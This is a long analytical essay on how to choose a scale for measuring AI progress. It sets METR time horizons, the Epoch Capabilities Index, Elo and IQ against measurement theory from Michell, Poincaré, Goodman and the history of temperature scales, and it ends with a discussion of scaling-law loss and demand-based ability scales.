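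Critics have a rule of thumb that is compatible with joelbkr's, though the two seem to conflict if the reader ignores the axes. Gapminder's *The Straight Line Instinct*, a short guide from a foundation that teaches people to read global statistics, advises readers to remember that straight lines are rare, and lists "doubling lines" among the other shapes that trends take. A doubling line is what joelbkr means by a straight line, because he draws it on a logarithmic axis.

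The two defences also apply to different axes. Hours are the natural unit, but progress is roughly a straight line only in the logarithm of hours, which is not a unit anyone buys or sells. A forecaster who extends that line relies on its track record, and needs the natural unit only to interpret the forecast.

In the comments on Lizka's essay, one reader suggested that straight lines tend to stay straight on the axes she trusts, and asked whether the same is true of other scales. The reader thought that if someone transformed an arbitrary benchmark's axis with a simple function so that past progress looked straight, the line might stay straight, and asked for a counterexample.

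Some order-preserving transformation will straighten any series of rising scores, so a straight trend is not enough to justify a scale. In the extreme case, if each record-setting model's capability were defined as its release date, progress would always be perfectly straight, but the line would be useless for forecasting. A useful scale needs a rule that scores a model without using its release date, and the forecaster has to choose that rule before the new models arrive. The logarithm of the time horizon meets the first condition, and since 2025 it has met the second. A transformed benchmark score could meet both too, so the reader's suggestion is reasonable as long as the function is simple and has few adjustable parts. The danger is that forecasters will select measures because their trends look straight. A comment on joelbkr's essay quotes Gordon Moore as saying that Moore's law had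 come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks straight on semi-logarithmic paper.

### Chess in Elo and in odds

Natural units don't settle the shape of progress when an activity has several of them, as chess does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that papers sometimes describe chess as a field in which AI has improved only linearly, in contrast to others. The improvement has been roughly linear in Elo ratings, but Elo is a logarithm of winning odds, so the same papers could have reported exponential improvement in the odds.

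Suppose a chess program starts level with some fixed opponent and gains 400 Elo points every decade. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

| Decades | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

By the third decade the chance of winning has almost stopped rising, although the odds still grow tenfold. The two measures are equally natural, since both come directly from game results. Which one matters depends on the purpose, because a bookmaker cares about the odds, while a player who has to win one particular game cares about the chance of winning.

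None of these numbers quite measures skill at chess, either. The best programs now never lose to human players, so their odds against people have no clear upper limit, but few would conclude that they are infinitely better at chess. Part of their advantage is that they don't make the clear mistakes that decide most games between strong humans, which raises their winning odds enormously.

### Whether the exponential describes people

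A similar doubt applies to hours. The time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. If it does, a steady rise in the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do will appear as exponential growth in hours, because of how the human completion times METR measured increase with difficulty.

Suppose that each extra step of difficulty triples the time a person needs, so that four tasks in order of difficulty take 10, 30, 90 and 270 minutes. An AI that climbs one step a year has a horizon that triples every year. In general, if *d* is a task's difficulty, *a* is the ability of the person timed and *D* is the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time, then:

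human time = e^(*d* − *a*)

horizon = e^(*D* − *a*)

When *D* rises by a constant amount each year, the horizon grows by a constant factor.

Psychologists have found something like this pattern in people. The times people take on tests, from simple reaction tests to untimed online ones, are roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve). A common model treats the logarithm of a person's time on a test item as the item's demands minus the person's ability or speed, plus random variation. In that model, a less able person takes a constant multiple of a more able person's time.

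The times METR collected from different people on the same task look similar. METR notes that the arithmetic mean of people's times on a task would be about 25% higher, on average, than the geometric mean. If the times are lognormal, this gap means that people typically differ by a factor of about two. Groups with different experience differ more, so a task's length depends on what kind of person does it. On METR's own software fixes, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted the AI models' success well, and that the models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same factors held for the whole suite, a five-hour horizon would be between 17 minutes and an hour of a maintainer's time.

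Some tasks hardly have a length. It makes little sense to ask how many hours an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity, because most would never have done it. METR's data has a milder form of this problem. Of the 558 human attempts at its longer tasks, METR counted only the 286 successful ones towards the human times. METR says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but also that its measured task lengths would have been greater if it had treated a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it.

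Logarithms also describe AI performance well. Kwa and colleagues found that models' average success rate on a task falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans (R² of about 0.8). Success therefore falls by about as many percentage points when task length goes from one minute to two as when it goes from one hour to two. The horizon adds little information to a plain count of tasks solved. Across the models METR measured, each additional six percentage points of the suite solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. A trend that would be nearly a straight line in an ordinary benchmark score becomes an exponential when it is expressed in hours of human time.

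This is a serious objection to reading the exponential as a fact about intelligence, but it doesn't show that the logarithm is the true scale. Lognormal times show that people differ by factors, but not that each tripling of the time is an equal step of difficulty, because the model defines difficulty that way. One could equally say that a 270-minute task is 27 times as hard as a 10-minute one. Incomes are roughly lognormal too, but that doesn't make the dollar the wrong unit for income. The objection ultimately relies on the intuition that a mathematics student may answer in a minute what would take a layman weeks of study, yet most people would hesitate to call the student thousands of times better at mathematics.

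Hours could also describe the AI itself. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before something goes wrong. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate for each hour of human work that a task contains, halving the rate doubles the horizon. Exponential growth in the horizon would then mean an exponential fall in the rate of mistakes. A constant rate implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was a quarter to a sixth, so a constant rate fits only roughly. Tasks of equal length probably differ in how many chances to fail they contain.

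### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

If capability were linear in minutes, recent history would look very strange. METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later, at 719. (The 320 minutes in the January table predate METR's correction of March 2026.)

| Scale | All progress up to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
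| Minutes, from zero | 293 | 426 |
| Doublings, from GPT-2's two seconds | 13.1 | 1.3 |

One update of an existing product added more minutes than all earlier AI progress, including the invention of language models and reasoning models, but it added only about a tenth as many doublings.

These numbers are unreliable. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, since it fell a lot when the public tasks were removed, and on 80% horizons the step was only about 40% as large as all the earlier gains combined. But better data would still give an odd result, because with a doubling time of seven months, the latest seven months always add as many minutes as all the years before them. Discounting the horizons for messier work doesn't change this, because cutting every horizon by the same factor leaves the comparison unchanged. One can avoid the conclusion only by denying that capability is linear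 in minutes.

Whether the conclusion is absurd depends on what the minutes are meant to measure. There is nothing paradoxical about someone whose savings double every year saving more in the latest year than in all earlier years together. Hours may be the right unit for work, which people buy by the hour, even if they are the wrong unit for intelligence. On this reading, Opus 4.6 added more than all earlier models combined to the length of job that a customer could hand over with an even chance of success, but it was not a greater intellectual advance than all of them combined.

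### Hours as a currency for work

This reply keeps the natural unit by narrowing the claim, but even the narrower claim needs care, because a task's length and its value are not interchangeable. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between how much a task paid and how often a model succeeded at it on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs. METR would have expected pay to be a decent guide to an engineer's hours, and its note does not explain the result. Uplift, another measure Lizka trusts, also moved differently from time horizons. In 2025 and early 2026, horizons rose from about one hour to about five, while METR's studies of programmers went from finding a slowdown of about 20% with AI help to finding a speed-up of about 20%, though the later figure comes with many caveats.

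METR claims much less for hours as a unit than many readers of its plot do. In January 2026 one of the time-horizon paper's main authors explained that a horizon is the amount of uninterrupted human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It is not how long the AI can work alone, since AI models usually finish much faster than people. A horizon also applies only to a particular kind of work. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes.

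A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand all shorter tasks to a model. Some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%, and the current tasks can't measure horizons at such rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

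METR also warns against treating a doubled horizon as doubled automation. An AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. Estimating how much a given horizon speeds up research would require measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves, for each combination of task length and horizon. This would require much richer data, such as screen recordings.

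At very long horizons, the meaning of the unit becomes unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job without feedback. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involves going back and forth with a human.

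The note's author stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030. He is less sure about individual models. He doesn't know whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is three and a half hours or six and a half, and he sees little point in asking whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

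## The view that the choice of scale is largely a convention

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale is the right one for measuring intelligence. Judging whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down requires at least an interval scale, but Lewis thinks that today's measures only roughly rank models and that the distances between them depend on assumptions. On this view, neither the ECI nor the time horizon is a scale of capability itself.

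IQ is a familiar example of a scale whose spacing is assumed. In the classical method, psychologists rank people by their test scores and then assign IQs so that the results follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Going from 100 to 115 takes a person past 34% of the population, and going from 115 to 130 takes them past another 14%. The two steps count as equal because psychologists chose a bell curve, not because anyone compared the two differences in intelligence and found them equal. The ECI doesn't force its models onto a bell curve, but Lewis argues that its link function also sets the spacing by assumption.

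### Two curves through the same scores

Ho and colleagues used the logistic link function for their main results and tried a clipped straight line as a check. With convenient constants, and with *C* for capability and *D* for difficulty as before, the two rules are:

logistic curve: score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*C* − *D*)))

clipped line: score = 0.5 + 0.2 · (*C* − *D*), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

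Suppose three models come out a year apart and score 50%, 75% and 95% on a benchmark of difficulty zero. Solving each formula for *C* gives:

| Model | Score | Capability (logistic curve) | Capability (clipped line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 75% | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| C | 95% | 2.94 | 2.25 |

Both rules reproduce the scores exactly and rank the models identically. Yet progress accelerated on the logistic curve, where the yearly gain rose from 1.10 to 1.85, and slowed on the clipped straight line, where it fell from 1.25 to 1.00. They differ because the last few percentage points take a lot of extra capability on the logistic curve, while every point takes the same amount on the straight line.

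Adding benchmarks gives some evidence about the shape of the curve, because the same set of capabilities has to fit the scores on all of them. If the logistic curve were exactly right, the same three models would score 12%, 29% and 72% on a benchmark two units harder with the same discrimination. A straight line fitted to those scores, using the capabilities in the last column, would miss them by about 5, 11 and 6 percentage points.

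Misses of that size are hard to detect in real data. On Ho and colleagues' full dataset, both curves had a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The clipped line had a slightly higher R² (0.868 against 0.864), and the logistic curve did better on AIC and BIC. Ho and colleagues concluded that the two perform similarly well.

Chess has better data than AI benchmarks for choosing between curves. Lewis notes that Elo ratings switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. For a gap of 800 points, the logistic curve gives the weaker player about a 1 in 100 chance, while Elo's original normal curve gives about 1 in 430. Thousands of games can reveal that difference, but AI benchmark results near 0% and 100% are too noisy to do so.

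Lewis concedes that the choice between such curves is a fairly minor problem. The choice could change whether the step from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.1 looks larger than the step from o3 to o3 pro, but the broad picture would stay much the same. ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so plotting ranks against release dates gives a similar graph.

A correlation of 0.97 is good evidence that the long-term rise is real, but it can't establish whether the rise is accelerating. The numbers from 1 to 10 also correlate 0.97 with their own squares, even though the numbers rise by 1 each time and the gaps between the squares grow from 3 to 19.

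Rank itself would be a poor scale, because it depends on how often companies release models. Lewis imagines Anthropic holding back a far better model while every other laboratory gives up. The top rank rises by one if Anthropic releases the model all at once, but by a hundred if it releases the same improvement as a hundred small upgrades.

### A separate curve for each benchmark

Lewis is more worried by the assumption that all benchmarks have the same curve. Differences in difficulty and discrimination shift and stretch the ECI's curve, but it is always logistic. The ECI therefore assumes that, on every benchmark, going from 27% to 50% takes about as much extra capability as going from 88% to 95%. Lewis sees little reason to believe this, and he observes that the real curves are only approximately S-shaped, some less so than others.

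Without this assumption, the spacing disappears. Let a model's expected score on benchmark *b* be *f*ᵦ(*C*), where *f*ᵦ can be any rising curve. Now apply an order-preserving transformation *g* to every capability, and give each benchmark a new curve that first undoes the transformation:

*f*ᵦ(*C*) = *f*ᵦ(*g*⁻¹(*g*(*C*)))

Suppose a model with capability *C* is predicted to score *f*ᵦ(*C*) on benchmark *b*. If *g* is any strictly increasing function, replacing *C* with *g*(*C*) and each curve *f*ᵦ with *f*ᵦ(*g*⁻¹(·)) leaves every predicted score unchanged. More data can't help to choose between the two scales, so the scores determine only the order of the models.

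Mokken scaling, a method that the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken published in 1971, assumes that the chance of success on an item never falls as ability rises, but it doesn't assume any particular curve. It can therefore use items with very different curves, but it can only rank abilities, not measure the distances between them.

Schools face a similar problem when they follow children's progress over many years. No single test suits both a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old, so psychometricians link tests for different ages, which they call vertical scaling. Lewis considers this the closest human equivalent of the ECI. The same children can appear to learn faster and faster or to slow down depending on how the tests are linked, and there is little evidence to show which method is right.

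Psychometricians may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, while the ECI has far fewer benchmarks and models. Because the ECI has so little data, forecasters could mistake a change in the mix of benchmarks for a change in the pace of progress.

### Equal steps in a Rasch model

Stronger assumptions can also restore the spacing. The Rasch model assumes that all items have the logistic curve and the same discrimination. If that discrimination is 1, an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every item, much as a given gain in Elo has the same effect on the odds against every opponent. The ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks differ in discrimination (α). An extra unit of capability takes a model from 50% to 62% on a benchmark with α = 0.5, but from 50% to 88% on one with α = 2.

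When two benchmarks have the same curve and the same discrimination, one can even find equal steps without knowing what the curve is. Suppose three models score as follows:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 94% | 80% |

Model B does as well on the hard benchmark as model A does on the easy one, so B's lead over A exactly makes up for the difference in difficulty. Model C does as well on the hard benchmark as B does on the easy one, so C's lead over B makes up for the same difference, and the two leads are equal. This argument relies only on matching scores, so it holds for any steadily rising curve that the two benchmarks share.

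Lewis accepts that researchers might build a true interval scale by assembling benchmarks with nearly identical discriminations. They would need independent evidence that the scale was an interval one, because selecting benchmarks that fit the Rasch model and then citing the good fit would be circular. But even a successful scale would measure the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and ability at mathematics or programming could be related to those log-odds by almost any rising curve.

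His example of two job applicants shows how far log-odds and ability can diverge. Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An interviewer who can reliably detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% or more will choose Bob almost as often as Alice. Her lead in log-odds is therefore large with the first interviewer and small with the second, although she is 10% more productive in both cases.

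### Michell on whether abilities are quantities

Psychologists have argued about this for decades. Joel Michell presents the sceptical case in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997). He uses the traditional definition from physics, in which measuring a magnitude means finding its ratio to a unit of the same kind. This works only for quantities, whose levels can be added as well as ordered. Length is a quantity because a two-metre length is made up of two one-metre lengths.

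Whether mathematical ability is also a quantity is an empirical question. Michell argues that psychologists generally skipped it, designing tests and treating the results as measurements. The psychologist S. S. Stevens made this easier in 1946 by defining measurement as any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule.

Michell's position differs from conventionalism, although both cast doubt on the ECI's spacing. A conventionalist thinks several spacings are equally legitimate and people may choose the most convenient. Michell thinks it is a matter of fact whether an ability has quantitative structure. If it has none, every spacing misdescribes it. If it does have such structure, comparisons like the one between the easy and hard benchmarks could help to reveal it. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a general theory of such comparisons in 1964, and Michell has urged psychologists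 to use it.

Lewis also describes a puzzle from Michell about item response models. If every model above a test item's difficulty always succeeded and every model below it always failed, a model that passed ten items would be better than one that passed nine, but the results wouldn't show how much better. The spacing in an item response model comes from models succeeding only some of the time. With a slope of α = 1, models one and two units above an item's difficulty succeed 73% and 88% of the time. With α = 10, both almost always succeed, so the results can't separate them.

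It seems suspicious that a scale would disappear as its items become more accurate. Lewis replies that more accurate items may not be better, since they give only a yes or no, whereas a gradual item gives a probability, which contains more information. This reply depends on why models fail. If they fail at random because the questions are faulty, the failure rate carries little information about their ability.

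### Conventions about length, time and colour

Physical scales involve conventions too. On the usual scale, we add the lengths of rods laid end to end, so a two-metre rod and a three-metre rod make five metres. *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by Krantz, Luce and colleagues, explains that a scale based on multiplication would represent the same facts. If each rod's number is 2 raised to the power of its length in metres, the two rods have the numbers 4 and 8, and together they have 4 × 8 = 32. The new scale preserves the order of all rods and correctly predicts the result of joining them. On this scale, the number for a vine that grows by a metre a year doubles every year.

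The ECI formula allows the same rewriting. Let *S* = e^*C* for the model and *T* = e^*D* for the benchmark. Then:

score = *S*^α / (*S*^α + *T*^α)

*C* and *S* give identical predictions, but a steady gain of one unit a year in *C* becomes growth by a factor of 2.7 a year in *S*. Even the equal steps in the Rasch example could be read as adding the same amount each time or as multiplying by the same factor.

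The freedom to choose a scale causes no practical problems in measuring length. Everyone uses the additive scale, and anyone who preferred a different one could convert between them. One rod is as long as five others laid end to end on any scale. Disputes about AI capability scales have no comparable fact to appeal to, because nobody knows how to combine capabilities the way rods can be combined. Hours of work can be added, but they are a property of tasks rather than of AI systems.

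The French mathematician Henri Poincaré made a similar point about time in *The Measure of Time* (1898). People can't directly sense whether an hour today is as long as an hour yesterday, so they rely on clocks, and clocks disagree. Astronomers had long used the Earth's rotation as their clock, but many thought the tides were slowing it. They chose to correct their clock for this slowing rather than give up the laws of mechanics. Poincaré concluded that no way of measuring time is truer than another, but that some are more convenient because they keep the laws of mechanics simple.

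In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), Henri Poincaré argued that experiments can't test the geometry of space on its own. They test it together with assumptions about how rulers and light rays behave, so a physicist can keep a preferred geometry by changing those assumptions. Benchmark scores likewise test a capability scale only together with link functions, which relate capability to scores. A forecaster who is free to change the link functions can describe the same results as steady or exponential progress.

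But Poincaré's kind of convenience is hard to achieve. A good clock simplifies the description of moving planets, pendulums and falling stones all at once, which is much harder than straightening one plot of AI progress.

Simplicity also depends on vocabulary, as the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined after that date. "Green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green".

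Forecasters who prefer simple curves, as Kwa and colleagues did, could choose different curves depending on whether they think in minutes or log-minutes.

Goodman's solution was to favour words that people have long used in successful predictions. He called such words "entrenched". Hours are far more entrenched than ECI points, which date from 2025, but most of the successful predictions made in hours were about things other than AI.

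### Harmless and consequential conventions

The choice of a zero and a unit does not change the relative sizes of gains, but it does affect the margins of error. Epoch AI fixes the ECI values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so these two models have no margin of error, and the margin for any other model reflects uncertainty about its position relative to them.

The choice of spacing can change which of two gains was larger and whether progress accelerated. It can also change the predicted date if the forecaster draws a new straight line on the new scale.

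The GPT series shows both kinds of convention. In a fit that included older data, Ho and colleagues put a GPT-3 model at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step less noticeable, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable because the data are sparse.

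Lewis's simpler explanation is that the sizes of these steps largely reflect the modelling assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions. Changing the scale's zero or unit cannot reconcile the steps with those impressions, but a mild change of spacing comes close. Taking the logarithm of the three values makes the steps almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48.

How researchers group test questions can also affect the spacing. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone arbitrarily split a benchmark into two similar halves, their method would in effect count it twice, even though no model's answers had changed. They also repeated the fit 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The median estimate of progress was 0.54 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. This check doesn't test whether the logistic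 curve is right, because all of the fits used it.

### Limits on the choice

Some scales are plainly bad. Raising every ECI value to the power of 250 would keep the models in the same order, but the increase from 149 to 150 would then be more than four times as large as the increase from 0 to 149. Lewis, who uses this power as a deliberately silly example, agrees that capability is closer to linear in ECI than in ECI to the power of 250.

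Lewis also rejects the extreme view that "capability" means only whatever a measure stipulates. Nobody can say exactly what makes a childhood happy, but defining happiness as the dollar value of the birthday presents would clearly be wrong. Avoiding absurd scales is not enough, though, because Lewis thinks that useful intervals require a scale that is almost exactly right.

That requirement is too strict for some claims, because people can often rank differences as well as levels. In Lewis's example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly larger. A scale that ranks differences lies between an ordinal and an interval scale. It can support the claim that progress accelerated, but it can't show that progress became twice as fast.

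*Foundations of Measurement* shows that such rankings could even determine an interval scale, if people could consistently rank all the differences within a sufficiently fine-grained collection. In practice, people can't rank nearly that many differences. Lewis doubts that anyone can rank the small gaps in democracy between Britain and other European countries, or say whether China is further from Turkey than Turkey is from Norway. Countries can also fall short of democracy in different ways, as Singapore and Serbia do.

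Comparing AI models raises the same problems. Most people would probably agree that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from o3 to o3 pro. But disputes about acceleration usually concern closer comparisons, and people disagree even about how the large steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 compare.

A convention can also be better or worse for a particular purpose. A reader who replied to Lewis's essay says that engineers list the outcomes they need to know about and the things they can measure, then build and test models that connect the two. The ECI method does fairly well by this standard if the outcome is a model's time horizon. The R² is 0.85 for Ho and colleagues' capability scores, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath has an R² of 0.97, but that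 is based on only about ten models.

The ECI's ability to predict METR's time horizons is some evidence for its spacing, since a badly warped scale would probably have predicted them less well. The evidence is limited because both measures use a logistic curve, and that shared convention could partly explain why they agree.

A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the ECI uses more data, and more varied data, than the time horizon, so if AI progress is linear, the ECI is much more likely to be linear than the logarithm of the horizon. Varied data reduce the influence of any one test's quirks, but they protect less against an assumption that the index applies to every test, such as the logistic curve.

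IQ has remained useful despite similar objections. Researchers average IQs and use them in regressions, and Lewis thinks the results are usually sensible because these methods still work when the scale is somewhat distorted. The conclusions also often concern only order, such as which of two groups scored higher.

The choice of scale matters more for questions about the shape of a relationship. If an outcome rises at an increasing rate with IQ, extra intelligence may bring increasing returns, or each point near the top of the IQ scale may represent a larger difference in intelligence. The same ambiguity affects whether AI progress is linear or exponential.

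## The view that explanatory power can justify a scale

As with AI capability today, it was once unclear whether equal steps on a temperature scale were equal differences in temperature. In the 1750s, people could tell that 90°C was hotter than 80°C, but whether that step was as large as the one from 10°C to 20°C depended on which liquid filled the thermometer. A century later, physicists had an answer that didn't depend on any liquid. Some researchers hope to find a similar answer for AI capability. They think a scale has the right spacing if laws expressed in its units are simple, hold across many cases and correctly predict the effects of interventions such as training a model on more data.

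A conventionalist such as Poincaré could accept a scale chosen for its explanatory power as the most convenient one, while a realist would call it the true one. Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute, because the laws stated on that scale would keep working on new cases either way.

### Thermometers that disagreed

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, in *Inventing Temperature* (2007), describes how physicists got there. Early thermometer makers marked the height of the liquid in melting ice and in boiling water, then divided the distance between the marks into equal degrees. Lecture slides from NYU reproduce Chang's comparison of three liquids:

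| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers set them that way. If an object warms by a steady 25 degrees an hour on the mercury thermometer, the water thermometer shows hourly gains of 5, 21, 31 and 43 degrees, so the warming seems to accelerate.

To find out which liquid expands evenly, one would have to plot its volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate. Chang calls this circle "the problem of nomic measurement", because measuring a hidden quantity requires a law that links it to something observable, and testing that law requires values of the hidden quantity.

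The Swiss natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water. Equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. Critics replied that the calculation assumed water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer.

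In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault set a more modest test, comparability, which required thermometers of the same type to agree with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Regnault therefore preferred air, although he hadn't shown that it expands evenly, and thermometers that agree can still share the same distortion.

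### Temperature from an ideal engine

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that didn't mention any particular substance. He found one in the ideal heat engine that the French engineer Sadi Carnot had described in 1824. The engine takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and passes the rest to a cold body, with no friction or other losses. Its efficiency depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, whatever gas or liquid is inside. In 1854 Thomson and James Joule used this to define the ratio of two temperatures:

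*T*(hot) / *T*(cold) = heat taken in / heat passed on

If an ideal engine takes 600 joules from a hot body and passes 300 to a cold one, the hot body has twice the absolute temperature of the cold one. The other 300 joules become work, so the engine is 50% efficient. On the absolute scale, "twice as hot" therefore has a physical consequence that engineers can use.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and Joule still needed a way to connect the definition to real thermometers. They forced gases through a porous plug, measured the slight change in temperature, and calculated how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. Between freezing and boiling, the corrections were a small fraction of a degree. They made these measurements with ordinary thermometers, so the method was still partly circular. Chang responds that scientists can start from an imperfect standard, use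 it to build a better theory, and then use the theory to correct the standard, a process he calls "epistemic iteration".

### Four tests

The history suggests four tests for an AI scale:

- **Agreement:** methods that rest on different assumptions should find the same relative gaps between models.
- **Prediction:** the scale should help to predict results that played no part in building it.
- **Stability:** replacing the test questions or the measuring instrument should change at most the zero and the unit.
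- **Causal role:** the quantity should appear in laws that say what will happen when someone changes a model or its training.

A scale's explanatory success supports its spacing only if a scale with the same order but different spacing would have done worse. Many results in AI evaluation don't meet this condition. A rank correlation, for example, uses only the order of the scores. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that the type of scale depends on the strength of the axioms behind it, so a consistent ranking alone gives only an ordinal scale.

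### Prediction loss

Prediction loss has the best empirical laws of any AI measure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

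Loss falls predictably as developers use bigger models and more data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this law to more than 400 training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling would remove, because text is never fully predictable.

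The team used its results to predict the effect of an intervention. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The analysis implied that a smaller model trained on more data would do better with about the same compute. The team trained one, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

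Loss therefore does well on prediction and has a clear causal role, but it measures the wrong thing. The improvement of 0.06 in loss from Gopher to Chinchilla accompanied a rise of more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but the law for loss does not predict what effect a further 0.06 would have. Lewis compares loss to measures such as vocabulary size in people. Going from 2,000 words to 3,000 is a much bigger step in mastering a language than going from 30,000 to 31,000, although both add 1,000 words.

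Loss is also less stable than the simple formula suggests. It varies with the kind of text, such as code or poetry, and with how the text is divided into tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the formula in 2024 and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. Chinchilla removed about 19% of Gopher's avoidable loss with the original numbers, but about 14% with the new ones. Since o1, developers have also made models much more capable by training them to reason after they have learned to predict text, and the law for loss doesn't cover that extra training.

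### A general capability factor

A general factor such as the ECI comes closer to what people mean by capability. It also follows a simple law, in that the capabilities of the best models rose in nearly a straight line over time, even though Ho and colleagues put no dates into their statistical model. The factor also fits METR's time horizons closely, which counts as agreement between methods.

The case is weaker on the other tests. The ECI formula predicts most benchmark scores well, but it was fitted to those same scores, so this mostly shows that the formula describes the data. The scale is least reliable at the top, where forecasters need it most. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

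The factor has no clear causal role either. It summarises the tendency of models that do well on one benchmark to do well on others. More compute, better data and better algorithms could all produce that pattern, and the factor doesn't measure how much each contributes. Effective compute could be a common cause, if it is a single quantity.

### Scales of demand and ability

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, base their scales on what questions demand instead of on models' scores. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. For instance, a puzzle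 about what someone falsely believes may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for arithmetic.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the study's authors rated a sample of 900 question-rubric pairs, with three raters per pair, and met to settle large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement.

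The team then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on one scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 62% on the 3,785 questions that qualified for natural science, and its ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

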